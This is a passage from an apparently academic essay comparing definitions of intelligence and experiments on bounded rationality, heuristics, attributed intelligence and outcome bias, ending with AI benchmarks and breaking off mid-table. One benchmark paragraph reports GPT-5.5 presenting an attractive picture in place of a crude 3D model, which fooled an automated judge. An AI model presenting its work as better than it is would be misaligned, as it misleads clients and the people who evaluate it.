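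Stone (2020), in *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI*, accepts Wang's definition as "a" definition but not as "the" definition. Stone's main objection is that a field studying many features of intelligence needs many working definitions, and that a narrow one can be used to exclude people's work. Stone also finds Wang's definition inexact, since readers need two and a half pages of explanation to understand it. Rapaport (2020), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, complains that Wang set out to delimit a research area but offered only a theory of intelligence. Thórisson likes the definition partly because it directs researchers to a neglected problem.

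Researchers' aims may also affect how they apply the word. In the survey by Højer and colleagues, only 16.2% of respondents said that developing intelligent systems was one of their research goals, and this group was more likely than the rest to call the language models of the time intelligent. The survey can't show whether the goal influenced the judgment or the other way around.

The two sides, however, disagree about which definition is closer to ordinary usage. They give opposite verdicts on the same agent, and both appeal to what people would normally say.

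| Case | Legg and Hutter's formula | Wang's definition |
|---|---|---|
| A machine with unlimited computing power that examines every possibility | Can get the highest score | Not intelligent, because it never runs short |
| A machine whose fixed skills handle everything it meets | High score, if it can meet a wide range of environments | Not intelligent, because it never adapts |
| The rescue service misled by the landslide | Loses reward in that environment, but can still score well overall | Adaptive, given its experience |
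| Team 1, with its empty valley | No penalty, because the score uses expected reward | No penalty, because the evidence at the time sets the standard |

The definitions conflict most in the first two rows, where agents succeed without facing any shortage. They hardly differ on Team 1, and under both, one choice is not enough to count the team as intelligent.

The two definitions would conflict over failure only if a learner's adjustments were sensible given its experience and yet failed in nearly every environment. Its universal intelligence would be low, but Wang would have to call it adaptive. Such a learner is hard to imagine, though, because a long run of failures is also experience, and a system that didn't adjust to it would not be adapting.

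## Experiments with planners and people who must decide under a limit

Researchers who disagree about what "intelligence" means can still measure which ways of deciding work best when time or knowledge is short. Some have tested simulated robots, and others have tested rules of thumb or people.

### Robots that keep to their plans

The plan filter that Bratman and colleagues designed reduces deliberation but sometimes screens out a good opportunity. *Introducing the Tileworld* (1990), by Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette, describes a simulated world they built so that researchers could measure whether such a strategy helps overall. A robot moves around a grid, takes tiles to holes, avoids obstacles and earns points for each hole it fills. The researcher sets how quickly objects appear and disappear, so a hole may vanish while the robot is on its way or still deciding whether to go.

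David Kinny and Michael Georgeff used a simplified Tileworld in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents* (1991). They divided each robot's score by the maximum available to compare worlds that offered different numbers of points. Their "bold" robots finished one plan before considering another, while their "cautious" robots often stopped to reconsider. Bold robots did better when the world changed slowly, but cautious robots could do better when it changed quickly, because they noticed sooner that a hole had disappeared or a better one had appeared nearby.

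In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack ran a larger test in a richer Tileworld. The original robot had only one kind of goal and earned the same points however it filled a hole, so it had little to think about. In the new version, tiles and holes have shapes, and a matching tile earns more. The robot can carry several tiles at once, but it then burns fuel faster and has to fetch more of it.

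Pollack compared 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials of each combination, or 7,854 in all. Each trial lasted 80,000 ticks, where a tick is the time the robot takes to move one unit of distance. The most committed robot seldom reconsidered its plan before finishing it, while the least committed one stopped to weigh every change it noticed.

The most committed robot scored higher on average at every rate of change, but the evidence for a real difference was much stronger at some rates than at others. The t value in the table is the average difference between the two robots' scores divided by the uncertainty in that difference. Values above about 2 are unlikely to be due to chance.

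| Rate of change | t value |
|---|---|
| 1 (slowest) | 1.1 |
| 5 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 5.7 |
| 20 | 7.0 |
| 40 | 3.2 |
| 60 (fastest) | 0.7 |

The size of the advantage similarly rose to a peak and then shrank. In a slow world few new options appear, so the filter has little to remove, and the robot usually has time to consider them anyway. If weighing an option takes five ticks and ten options appear every 1,000 ticks, weighing them all takes 50 ticks. If 100 appear, it takes 500, or half the robot's time.

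Faster change also makes each missed opportunity matter more, since the robot will complete a smaller share of its possible tasks and has more need of the easy ones. Pollack attributes the peak to these two opposing effects. In the fastest world, both robots failed at all but a few tasks.

Once a robot was already very committed or very uncommitted, making it more so no longer affected its performance.

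These results support the filter as a policy, at least in this artificial world, although Pollack expected it to produce some bad choices. They don't show that the winning robot was bounded-optimal, because it beat only 13 variants of one design, and a different program on the same computer might have beaten them all. A low score in the fastest world also doesn't show that a robot is badly designed, since even a very good design might score low there.

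Memories can go out of date just as plans can. In *When Remembering and Planning are Worth it*, Madani, Burns and colleagues (2026) simulate an agent that must find its way past barriers from home to food every day. The food and the barriers may move overnight, and the agent has only uncertain information about its location. Yesterday's map may lead it into a barrier, so it needs ways of making and using maps that tolerate such errors.

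### Take-the-best

The limit in Tileworld is mainly time, while someone who has to say from memory whether Hamburg or Cologne has more inhabitants is limited mainly by what they know. In *Reasoning the Fast and Frugal Way*, Gigerenzer and Goldstein (1996) proposed take-the-best, a rule for answering such questions based on a single fact.

The rule relies on cues, which are facts that hint at the answer. For example, a German city with a soccer team in the top league is probably larger than one without. A cue's validity is the share of cases in which it points to the right city, counting only pairs that differ on it. If 100 pairs consist of one city with a team and one without, and the city with the team is larger in 80 of them, the cue's validity is 80%. The person ranks the cues from most to least valid, as well as they can judge, and then follows these steps:

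1. If you recognise only one of the cities, choose it. If you recognise neither, guess. If you recognise both, go on.
2. Try to recall whether each city has the highest-ranked cue you haven't yet tried.
3. Check whether the cue separates the cities. It does if you know that one city has it and you don't know that the other does.
4. If the cue separates them, stop searching. Otherwise go back to step 2 and try the next cue.
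5. Choose the city that has the cue. If no cue separates the cities, guess.

Suppose you know that the first city has no top-league team and can't remember whether the second does. That cue doesn't separate them, so you try the next one, which might be whether the city is a state capital. Only the first is, so you choose it. You never consider which of them has a university, even if you know.

The facts that take-the-best ignores might all point the other way, so Gigerenzer and Goldstein tested it on real data about German cities. They compared it with multiple regression, a standard statistical method that gives every cue a weight and adds up the results, and with several simpler methods that also combine cues. One of these, tallying, just counts the cues in each city's favour. If one city has only a soccer team and the other has a university, a state parliament and a fast train line, tallying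 chooses the second city, while take-the-best chooses the first if soccer is the top cue.

Take-the-best matched or beat all its rivals in speed and accuracy. Chater, Oaksford and colleagues (2003) report in *Fast, frugal, and rational* that it was almost identical in accuracy to regression and tallying, although it looked up only about a third of the cues. Gigerenzer's group later got similar results for house prices, professors' salaries and how many hours 35 mammal species sleep.

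Knowing less can even help, because of the first step. Suppose that a recognised city is larger than an unrecognised one 80% of the time, and that someone who recognises both cities and has to rely on cues is right 60% of the time. A person who has heard of every city will then score 60%. A person who has heard of only half of them will recognise exactly one city in about half of the pairs, both in a quarter and neither in a quarter. That person's score is

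0.5 × 80% + 0.25 × 60% + 0.25 × 50% = 67.5%

The second person has the higher success rate at this task. But it would be strange to call them more intelligent for not having heard of half the cities in Germany, and they would presumably do worse on most other questions about those cities.

Gigerenzer and Goldstein call the contest an existence proof that ways of thinking can succeed in the real world without satisfying "the classical norms of rational inference", such as the laws of probability. They want researchers to judge reasoning by how well it works in the environments that minds have adapted to, an approach known as ecological rationality. They take this from Simon, who compared rational behaviour to a pair of scissors because it depends on both the structure of the task and the computing ability of the person doing it, just as cutting depends on both blades.

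### Why a simple rule can work

Chater and colleagues accept that take-the-best performs impressively but deny that this makes the classical norms unnecessary. They distinguish between doing a rational calculation and behaving roughly as if one had done it. Aerodynamics explains the shape of a bird's wings even though the bird doesn't understand aerodynamics. Likewise, probability theory can explain why take-the-best works even though the people who use it don't calculate probabilities.

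An example with weighted cues shows how such an explanation might go. Suppose an ideal method would give three cues the weights 4, 2 and 1. If one city has only the first cue and its rival has the other two, the first city wins by 4 to 3. Each cue outweighs all the lower ones together, so the first cue that separates two cities always decides between them. Take-the-best then gives the same answer as the ideal method and saves the effort of adding. If the weights were 4, 3 and 2, the rival would win by 5 to 4 and take-the-best would choose the wrong city. Chater and colleagues note that members of Gigerenzer's own circle have used standard mathematical principles to analyse when the rule succeeds.

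Natural selection may explain why people have rules that work, but it doesn't explain why a particular rule works in a particular place, so it can't replace this kind of explanation.

Chater and colleagues also point out that multiple regression was never a norm of rationality. Adding up weighted cues is the right method only if the cues combine that way, and often they don't. So although regression is a useful tool, matching its performance with another rule doesn't show that one can reason well while violating probability theory.

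They then ran their own contest between take-the-best and four methods from psychology and AI. Two of the four compared each new pair of cities with stored pairs, one was a small neural network, and one was a decision tree, which asks a series of yes-or-no questions. Each method learned from some of the 6,806 ordered pairs that 83 cities can form. Take-the-best did better than the others when there were few pairs to learn from, and almost as well when there were many. The scores were so close overall that guessing city sizes seems a poor way to tell good methods apart. But the result with few pairs supports Gigerenzer and Goldstein, who recommend the rule for people who know little.

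Whether take-the-best is fast depends on the machine that runs it. Looking up three cues takes less time than looking up nine if the mind retrieves them one at a time. A brain that retrieves many facts at once could weigh all nine as quickly as three. Chater and colleagues point to speech, where listeners combine many sounds and visual hints almost immediately. So the contest can't show that take-the-best is the best program for a human brain unless we also have a theory of how the brain searches its memory.

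Whether people use the rule is a separate question. In two experiments by the psychologist Arndt Bröder, 28% and 53% of participants roughly followed take-the-best or a similar rule. Ben Newell and David Shanks made people pay for cues about which of two shares would do better. Anyone using take-the-best should have stopped buying at the first cue that favored one share over the other. People typically bought far more cues than that, though some bought too few and guessed. A closely related rule best described how a substantial minority of English magistrates decided whether to grant bail. Chater and colleagues conclude that take-the-best may be one of several strategies people have, with large differences between individuals.

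### Success as a defence of general methods

Ecological rationality combines the idea that success is the test of good reasoning with the idea that successful rules are usually fitted to a particular environment. Schurz (2014), in *Cognitive success*, accepts the first idea and argues that it does not imply the second.

Schurz contrasts standards based on success with standards based on intuition, under which a rule of logic is right because it seems right. He rejects standards based on intuition, partly because people's intuitions differ and these standards provide no way to decide between them. But he thinks success can justify general methods too. A valid argument never leads from true premises to a false conclusion in any setting. Its conclusion is also at least as probable as all its premises taken together, so someone who is 90% sure of each of two premises can be at least 80% sure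 of the conclusion.

Schurz defines success as finding many true and possibly relevant answers with little effort. He observes that the experiments on simple rules use much the same measure, because a method does better in them if it is right more often and worse if it needs more searching or computing. Under this school's success-based account, then, using more resources already makes a method less successful.

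Schurz argues that true predictions help people reach almost every goal, including goals other than truth, because choosing any action involves predicting what it will lead to. The main exception he allows is the placebo effect, where believing in a sleeping pill can help a person sleep even if the pill does nothing.

General methods also have limits. Suppose a rescue team knows that lost hikers without a torch stop walking at nightfall, and that this hiker has no torch. The team can deduce that the hiker stopped at nightfall, but the rule about hikers without a torch has to come from past cases. Schurz holds that no method of learning from past cases is best in every environment, which is why rules fitted to particular environments are useful.

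Those rules can mislead people when the environment changes. The soccer cue would give wrong answers in a country where the best teams play in small towns, and someone using take-the-best would get no warning, because the rule stops as soon as one cue gives an answer. The person needs a way to notice that the old ranking of cues no longer holds, and it has to work in more than one country. Schurz proposes a dual account of rationality that includes both general and local methods. This also seems the most sensible reading of the contests, because the simulations rank cues by their record before anyone applies the rule.

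### Anchoring as a limited number of adjustments

Gigerenzer and Goldstein started with a simple rule and tested whether it worked. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, start with the problem and the limits and work out which rule would be best. They apply bounded optimality to people by comparing the procedures that a particular brain can run in a particular environment. Like Icard, they value a procedure by its expected results minus a penalty for the resources it is expected to use. A researcher describes the problem and its ideal solution, then lists procedures the mind might use and the resources each would need. The researcher then finds the procedure that best balances results against resource use and compares its results with what people do. If they differ, the researcher revises the assumptions and tries again.

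Lieder, in *Précis of Beyond Bounded Rationality*, uses this method to explain anchoring, in which an initial figure pulls people's estimates towards it even when it is irrelevant. In Lieder's model, a person starts from that figure and makes a series of small adjustments that tend towards the best estimate. Each adjustment takes time, so at some point another one is not worth the time.

A simplified version shows how this produces a bias. Suppose the best estimate from a person's evidence is 50, and each adjustment halves the remaining distance to it. The person loses 1 point for each unit of error and 4 points for the time each adjustment takes. One person starts from an anchor of 90 and another from 10.

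| Adjustments | Estimate from 90 | Estimate from 10 | Cost of error | Cost of time | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 10 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| 1 | 70 | 30 | 20 | 4 | 24 |
| 2 | 60 | 40 | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| 3 | 55 | 45 | 5 | 12 | 17 |
| 4 | 52.5 | 47.5 | 2.5 | 16 | 18.5 |

Three adjustments give the lowest total cost, so the two people should stop at 55 and 45, even though they have the same evidence and the anchors were uninformative. Neither would gain by thinking longer. They only need a habit of stopping after about the right number of adjustments.

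In Lieder's model, the adjustments are partly random, so the estimate wanders instead of closing in steadily. In one of his illustrations, the anchor no longer influences the estimate after 250 adjustments, but it is best to make very few.

Both the model and its simplified version predict that the bias grows when the penalty for time rises and shrinks when the penalty for errors rises. At 8 points per adjustment, the best number of adjustments falls to two, and the estimates are 60 and 40. At 2 points per unit of error and the original time penalty, the best number rises to four, and the estimates are 52.5 and 47.5. Lieder and his colleagues confirmed both predictions in two experiments, whether people received an anchor or came up with their own. In simulations, the model also reproduced the known effects of alcohol, time pressure, distraction, extreme anchors and knowledge of the subject.

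This is good evidence that people vary their effort according to its benefits and drawbacks, but weaker evidence that they stop at the best point. In the simplified version, someone who always makes one adjustment too few would make two adjustments at first, one when time is penalized more heavily, and three when errors are. Their bias would grow and shrink just as the model predicts, although they would never make the best choice.

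Lieder's work on bets comes closer to measuring how good people's procedures are. Participants chose among several bets whose payoffs depended on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn, and they had to uncover the payoffs one at a time. A computer searched for the best procedure for each type of problem. When one colour was much more likely than the others and the stakes were low, it found a mixture of satisficing and take-the-best. Someone using this procedure looks only at what each bet pays for the most likely colour, and accepts the first bet that pays enough. In an example where the largest payoff was 25 cents and uncovering a payoff cost the equivalent of 1 cent, "enough" was about 16 cents.

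People used this procedure very often in the situations where it was best. But Lieder estimates that across different kinds of bets, their decisions were on average at most 88% as resource-rational as they could have been. In other experiments, people didn't use their resources perfectly at first, because they thought too little or too much, but they learned to do better.

### Choosing the costs to suit

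Critics object that a researcher who can choose the penalties for thinking can make almost any behaviour look optimal. In the simplified anchoring model, stopping after three adjustments is best if the penalty for each is between 2.5 and 5 points. Stopping after one is best if the penalty is between 10 and 20 points, and making no adjustment is best if it is more than 20. The researcher can make any stopping point optimal by choosing a suitable penalty, so a good fit to one set of answers doesn't show whether the person thought well.

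Besides changing the costs, a researcher could assume that each adjustment covers less distance, or that the person misjudges probabilities and then makes the best use of the misjudged numbers. These assumptions may be true, but a person who judged probabilities well and then used them badly might give the same answers. Ortega and colleagues raise the same problem about choosing a goal to fit the policy.

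Lieder and Griffiths reply, in part, that the limits in a model should come from evidence about the mind. The final step of their method lets the researcher stop revising once the assumptions are realistic enough, even if people still fall well short of the model. They don't expect people's rules of thumb to be perfectly resource-rational, and the 88% figure shows that the method can reveal that people fall short. However, that figure depends on the assumed cost of examining a payoff.

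The best way to keep the model testable is to estimate the cost of thinking in one situation and keep it fixed in the next. Suppose someone makes one adjustment, which implies a cost of between 10 and 20 points. If the penalty for errors then quadruples, a person with that cost should make three adjustments. If they still make only one, the model has failed. The researcher could rescue it by adding that extra thought becomes more tiring when the stakes are high, but that is a new claim about the person and needs its own test.

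Lieder's two anchoring experiments go some way towards this, because they varied the costs and tested which way the estimates moved. To show that people stop at the best point, researchers would also have to predict how far the estimates move, using costs measured elsewhere. Even without such a test, resource-rational analysis can help researchers discover how people think. When people consistently depart from its predictions, they may have a limit that nobody had noticed.

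### Which goal, and whose limits?

Each of these experiments needs a measure of success before it can begin. Pollack's robots collect points, take-the-best has to name the larger city, and Lieder's participants have to balance a good answer against what it takes to find it. Schurz explains why the results can't then justify the measure. To conclude that people should use the best means to a goal, we must first assume that they should pursue the goal. Experiments can show which procedures work best under which limits, but they can't establish which goal people should pursue.

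The same applies to the choice between standards of intelligence. Suppose two people start from an anchor of 90 when the best estimate is 50, and each stops adjusting at the best point for their speed of thought. The first thinks quickly, with a penalty of only 1 point per adjustment, and makes five adjustments to reach 51.25. The second thinks slowly, with a penalty of 8 points per adjustment, and stops after two, at 60.

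A psychologist could measure both people's speed, effort and errors, and defenders of the two standards could accept every figure yet still disagree about how to rank the two people, as they would with the two mail sorters. Testing another thousand people would make the figures more precise, but it wouldn't settle whether to compare the two answers directly or to compare each answer with the best that person could have given.

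## Experiments on whom observers call intelligent

In *Outcome or Strategy?* (2016), Kryven, Ullman and colleagues showed people short films of a mouse looking for food in a maze. After each film, viewers rated the mouse's intelligence from 1 (less intelligent) to 5 (more intelligent).

The mouse knows the layout of the maze but not where the food is, and the food is equally likely to be in any square the mouse hasn't seen. An efficient mouse takes a route that reveals many squares in few steps. It may still search every other room before it finds the food, while a mouse that searches badly may find it at once by luck.

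### Separating planning from luck

The computer program that generated the films gave each possible step a value, which was higher if the step led towards many unseen squares and lower if those squares were far away. *Attributed Intelligence* (Kryven, 2018), a thesis that reanalyses the experiments and adds new ones, gives a small maze as an example. From its starting corner, the mouse sees that two edges of the maze are empty, which leaves ten unseen squares. Going east is worth 0.148 and going south 0.093, so an efficient mouse goes east.

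Kryven and colleagues gave some of the other mice one or more of three peculiarities:

- Some slip, which means that they occasionally take a less valuable step.
- Some forget which squares they have seen and go back to check them.
- Some start with hidden knowledge of where the food is. Viewers had no reason to think that a mouse knew this, so a mouse that went straight to the food looked lucky.

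The probability that a slipping mouse takes a given step is

P(step) = e^(value of the step ÷ τ) ÷ (the sum of e^(value ÷ τ) over all possible steps)

where τ controls how often it slips. If τ is 0.05, the mouse in the example goes east 75% of the time and south 25%.

A mouse that goes south may therefore have slipped or may have a hunch that the food is there. The model assumes that the viewer infers the most likely cause from the route. Suppose a viewer considers the two kinds of mouse equally common, and a mouse with the hunch always goes south. After seeing a mouse go south, the viewer should be 80% sure that it had the hunch (1 ÷ 1.25). Each further step gives the viewer more evidence.

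Kryven and colleagues then ranked the kinds of mouse by their average performance over many random mazes, and tested whether viewers' ratings followed that ranking. Kryven's thesis defines efficiency as the expected outcome. So viewers who reward good planning in these films are still judging by success, averaged over many mazes.

### Two kinds of viewer

The table gives the average ratings from both experiments. The last two columns divide the viewers in Experiment 2 into those who judged mainly by planning and those who judged mainly by outcome.

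| Mouse | Experiment 1 (12 viewers) | Experiment 2 (30 viewers) | Judged by planning (19) | Judged by outcome (11) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient and lucky | 4.7 | 4.5 | 4.3 | 4.9 |
| Efficient and unlucky | 4.6 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| Hidden knowledge | 3.9 | 4.3 | 4.0 | 4.9 |
| Slips | 4.1 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 3.3 |
| Slips and forgets | 3.0 | – | – | – |
| Film stops after an efficient choice | – | 3.5 | 3.6 | 3.2 |
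| Film stops after an inefficient choice | – | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Highly forgetful and inefficient | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.3 |

In Experiment 1, luck made almost no difference to the ratings of efficient mice. Mice with hidden knowledge were rated about 0.8 points lower than efficient mice, although their knowledge helped them find the food sooner. The ranking by efficiency explained 54% of the variation in ratings, while the length of the route and the number of squares revisited together explained 32%. But twelve people at one university are too few to show how common this way of judging is.

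Experiment 2 used online participants, and half of the films stopped after the mouse had chosen a room but before it found anything. On average, efficient mice were now rated 0.47 points higher when they were lucky, but this gap is not statistically significant in the thesis's analysis, which compares the average ratings of whole films instead of individual ratings. There were only three films of lucky efficient mice and four of unlucky ones, so one odd film could have changed the result.

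Viewers also disagreed much more than the average suggests. Those who judged by outcome rated lucky efficient mice 1.54 points higher than unlucky ones, while the others rated the unlucky ones slightly higher. When the film stopped early, viewers who judged by planning still preferred the efficient choices by about 0.3 points, while those who judged by outcome rated both kinds of choice about the same, as one would expect if they were waiting for a result.

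Kryven and colleagues grouped the viewers partly by how closely their ratings followed the length of the route, so it is unsurprising that one group preferred short routes. The viewers' written explanations of how they had decided are better evidence for the division. One viewer considered whether the mouse "checked every nook and cranny", and another considered how long the mouse took to find the food. Two people classified these explanations and agreed that eight of the 30 viewers had judged by outcome, and all eight were in the group that preferred short routes.

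### Judging plans takes skill

*Plans or Outcomes*, a later paper by Kryven, Ullman and colleagues, reports three experiments with the maze task. Participants used both the plan and the outcome as signs of intelligence, and they still judged the plan when they couldn't see the outcome. How much weight participants gave to each was related to their capacity for cognitive reflection, which means checking a tempting first answer before accepting it.

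In one of the similar experiments in Kryven's thesis, 94 people searched 12 mazes themselves and then rated films that replayed other people's searches. Efficient searchers scored about the same whether they were lucky or unlucky. Among unlucky searchers, efficient ones scored 1.41 points higher than inefficient ones. Among lucky searchers, the gap was only 0.41 points and not statistically significant, so a quick find seems to have made up for much of the bad planning.

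This time even the people who said they judged by outcome rated efficient choices higher when the film stopped early, by 3.35 to 2.98. Searching the mazes first may have taught them to recognise a good plan, but we can't be sure without a comparison group that skipped the practice. People who planned better also distinguished more sharply between efficient and inefficient searchers (correlation .54).

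Another experiment in the thesis included the Cognitive Reflection Test, which has three problems with tempting wrong answers. In the best-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants who solved at most one problem rated efficient searchers 0.89 points higher when the searchers were lucky. Among participants who solved more, the difference was less than 0.1 points.

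These correlations fit the explanation that Kryven and colleagues prefer, which is that people judge the plan if they have enough information and mental capacity, and otherwise rely on the outcome. The correlations don't prove that judging by outcome is a mistake. The mazes were simple enough for most adults to solve, but even a viewer who plans well might have to wait for the result before rating a grandmaster's chess moves or a surgeon's choice of technique.

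### Good decisions that end badly

The mouse found the food in every film that ran to the end, so an "unlucky" mouse took longer but still succeeded. The maze experiments therefore don't show how people judge an agent that chooses well but fails. The closest evidence comes from research on outcome bias, the tendency to rate the same decision higher if it turned out well.

In 1988, Jonathan Baron and John Hershey reported five experiments on how a decision's outcome affects people's judgment of it. In the first, 20 students rated 15 medical decisions that differed only in who made them and how they turned out. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated one of the cases with 692 people online. In that case, a 55-year-old man has a heart condition that causes pain and has forced him to stop working. An operation would relieve the pain and raise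 his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. Either he or his physician decides to go ahead.

On these figures the operation is a good choice. The man can expect to live another 10 years without it and 15 with it, or 13.8 (0.92 × 15) if the stated life expectancy leaves out deaths from the operation itself. A failed operation doesn't change this calculation, so on a resource-bounded account the decision deserves the same rating either way.

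Each participant read about only one outcome and rated the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The effect size is the difference between the average ratings, divided by the typical spread of individual ratings.

| Who decided | Rating after success | Rating after failure | Effect size | Effect size in 1988 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician | 1.81 | 0.45 | 1.10 | 0.53 |
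| Patient | 1.76 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.21 |

These are large effects. FORRT's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists this as the only replication of the 1988 study and records it as successful. The effect sizes in the two studies are hard to compare because the students in 1988 rated both outcomes, and some remembered their earlier rating and repeated it. Aiyer and colleagues also used only one case. Because nobody rated the decision without knowing the outcome, we can't tell whether success raised the ratings, failure lowered them, or both.

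Participants rated the decision lower when the operation failed, but their average ratings were still above zero, meaning more right than wrong.

Aiyer and colleagues also asked participants whether they should take the outcome into account. The average answer was above 4 on a scale where 5 meant "definitely yes", so most participants were following a standard they accepted. Anyone who calls this a bias has to explain why the standard is wrong. Only 44 participants answered on the "no" side of the scale. They seem to have broken their own rule, because their ratings were still higher after success (1.71) than after failure (0.96).

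### When an outcome is good evidence

When observers can't see someone's reasoning, the outcome gives them some evidence of its quality. Suppose half of all rescue teams read the evidence, search the likelier valley, and find the hiker 30% of the time. The other half choose a valley on a whim and find the hiker 20% of the time. An observer who hears only that a team found its hiker should raise the probability that the team read the evidence from 50% to 60%. If the team failed, the probability should fall to about 47%.

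Judging by a single outcome is only slightly better than guessing, but if a team has found 30 hikers in 100 independent searches, the observer should be about 94% sure that it is careful. People who hire a guide, a surgeon or an investment manager seldom see how that person reasons, so asking about the person's record is sensible.

If the observer has instead read the same evidence as the team and knows why it chose valley A, they learn nothing more about how well the team chose when the hiker is found. The chance of success in valley A was 30% either way. An observer who still raises the team's rating is judging the same choice differently because of where the hiker happened to be.

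The readers of the heart case were close to this position, since Aiyer and colleagues had told them the risk and checked that they remembered it. They could still have doubted that 8% was the right figure for this patient. Suppose a reader thinks the patient's true risk was equally likely to be 8% or 24%. If the patient dies from the operation, the probability that it was 24% rises to 75%. This counts against the physician only if the physician could have found out about the higher risk beforehand, for example by ordering another test.

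Such doubts might explain why a failure lowered the physician's rating more than the patient's, but some participants may instead have been judging whether the physician had the right to decide rather than how well the physician reasoned. When participants gave reasons for their ratings, 45 raised ethical concerns about the physician's decision and only three about the patient's.

Kryven and colleagues suggest that some viewers of the maze films may also have attributed a mouse's luck to an invisible skill, such as a good sense of smell. Those viewers would have been nearly right about the mice with hidden knowledge, which did know where the food was. But this doesn't justify rating the efficient, unlucky mice only 3.3. The films showed each mouse's whole search, so viewers could see that these mice had chosen their routes well and that the food was in an unhelpful place.

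People also judge by outcomes when better evidence is available. Aiyer and colleagues describe research on basketball coaches, who were more likely to change their strategy after a loss than after a win, even when the loss was too narrow to be informative. A coach has watched the whole game and should know whether a missed last-second shot is evidence about the strategy.

### Showing people the program

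In two other experiments, observers could see how the agents worked. Bigelow and Ullman (2025), in *People Evaluate Agents Based on the Algorithms That Drive Their Behavior*, taught nearly 600 people a simple programming language, then showed them pairs of programs that steered a robot through the same maze and asked them to choose the better program in each pair. About 60% of the participants had never programmed before.

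| Difference between the programs | Chose the program in Experiment 1 | Chose it in Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One reaches the goal in fewer steps | 96% | 88% |
| One is shorter | 89% | 66% |
| One would solve more other mazes | 62% | 62% |

In the pairs on the last row, the two robots behaved equally well in the maze on the screen. In one pair, both moved forward until they hit a wall and never reached the goal. Most participants still preferred the program that would have solved more mazes. Their choice fits Block's view that the processing behind a behaviour matters.

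The 62% majority is modest, perhaps because some people couldn't tell which program was more general. When Bigelow and Ullman asked another group directly which program would solve more mazes, only 63% chose correctly.

The preference for more general programs is compatible with a success-based account, because a program that solves more mazes has a higher success rate over all of them. The preference for shorter programs is harder to explain this way, because the programs in those pairs did equally well on the maze shown and were about equally general. When people were asked which program would solve more mazes, a majority chose the longer one, so that expectation doesn't explain the preference either. People may have preferred an economical method, or just tidy code, since they were asked which program was "better" and not which was more intelligent.

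### Excusing an agent's limits

None of these experiments varied the agent's limits to test whether observers would make allowances for them. The comparison involving forgetful mice comes closest. A mouse with a poor memory may be right to recheck a room, because it can't remember whether the room was empty. On a resource-bounded account that treats memory as a limit, such a mouse could deserve a high rating. But in Experiment 1, observers rated mice that slipped and forgot at 3.0, compared with 4.1 for mice that only slipped.

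Viewers may have regarded a good memory as part of intelligence, or they may not have realised the mice were forgetful. The film kept showing the squares a mouse had already seen, and Kryven thinks viewers probably assumed the mouse could see them too. In that case, going back looked pointless rather than prudent. A fairer test would tell viewers about each mouse's memory before they rated the mouse.

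Success was also more likely in these experiments than it was for Team 1 in the rescue case. Every mouse eventually found its food, and the heart patient had a 92% chance of surviving the operation. Participants might be more forgiving when an agent fails at something nobody could have done reliably, or they might refuse to call any attempt intelligent when failure was so likely. Researchers could test this by describing the same sensible choice with a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of success and asking people to rate the agent's intelligence after the choice fails.

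Even a clear answer would show only how people use the word "intelligent". Most viewers might call a forgetful mouse unintelligent because they value memory, because they misread the film, or because they dislike watching it go round in circles. Only the first reason bears on what a measure of intelligence should include.

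## How AI systems are scored: success rates and budgets

Most tests of AI systems count completed tasks. Some also report the resources used, and a few include them in the score. A published score seldom shows whether a system that failed could have done better with the same resources.

### Counting finished projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) comes close to a pure measure of success. It collects 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Each consists of a brief, the files needed for the job, and the work a professional delivered. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

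An AI agent, here a language model that can run programs on a computer, receives the brief and the files. Three people then compare its work with the professional's. The project counts as done if a majority decide that the agent's work is at least as good and that a reasonable client would accept it. The main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects done, with no partial credit.

The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. In 2026 the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Anthropic's model Fable 5. By November a later model, Fable 5.2, had reached 41.3%, about twice the score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

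Even these scores depend on a budget. For its 2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety allowed up to 24 hours per project and $50 in usage fees, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more for the same amount of text. It also added a second agent that criticised the first one's work and sent it back for revision. Some of the rise from 2.5% to 15.8% may therefore come from more favourable test conditions. The center chose spending caps that most projects would not reach, so the score roughly measures what a model can do when money is not the main constraint.

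The score also depends on how carefully the work is checked. An automated judge the center tried passed 17.9% of the projects by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while human judges passed 6.25%. For one bathroom design, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture, but the 3D model it supposedly showed was crude.

The same models can look much weaker when they are scored against a pass mark. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

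### What a buyer needs to know

Suppose a client can pay a professional $200 or try an agent first, and the agent succeeds 41.3% of the time. The client can recognise a failure at once and then hires the professional. If each attempt costs $50, the average bill is

$50 + 0.587 × $200 = $167.40

At $150 an attempt, the average bill is $267.40, and the client should go straight to the professional. Trying the agent first saves money only if an attempt costs less than $82.60. The client needs to know the success rate and the price, but not whether the agent made the best use of its abilities.

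Mazeika and colleagues also propose autoflation, a measure of how much cheaper the whole set of projects becomes if each client uses the cheapest method that works. For 100 projects like the one above, with attempts at $50, autoflation would be 31%. But the formula leaves out the cost of failed attempts. Clients who can't tell in advance which projects the agent will complete would save only about 16%.

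*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) reports success and cost side by side. It gave AI agents 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert about a day or less. Agents could search the web and write programs. The test set no spending limit but cut off most tasks after eight hours. The last column below shows each agent's total cost divided by the number of problems it solved.

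| Agent's model | Problems solved | Total cost | Cost per solved problem |
|---|---|---|---|
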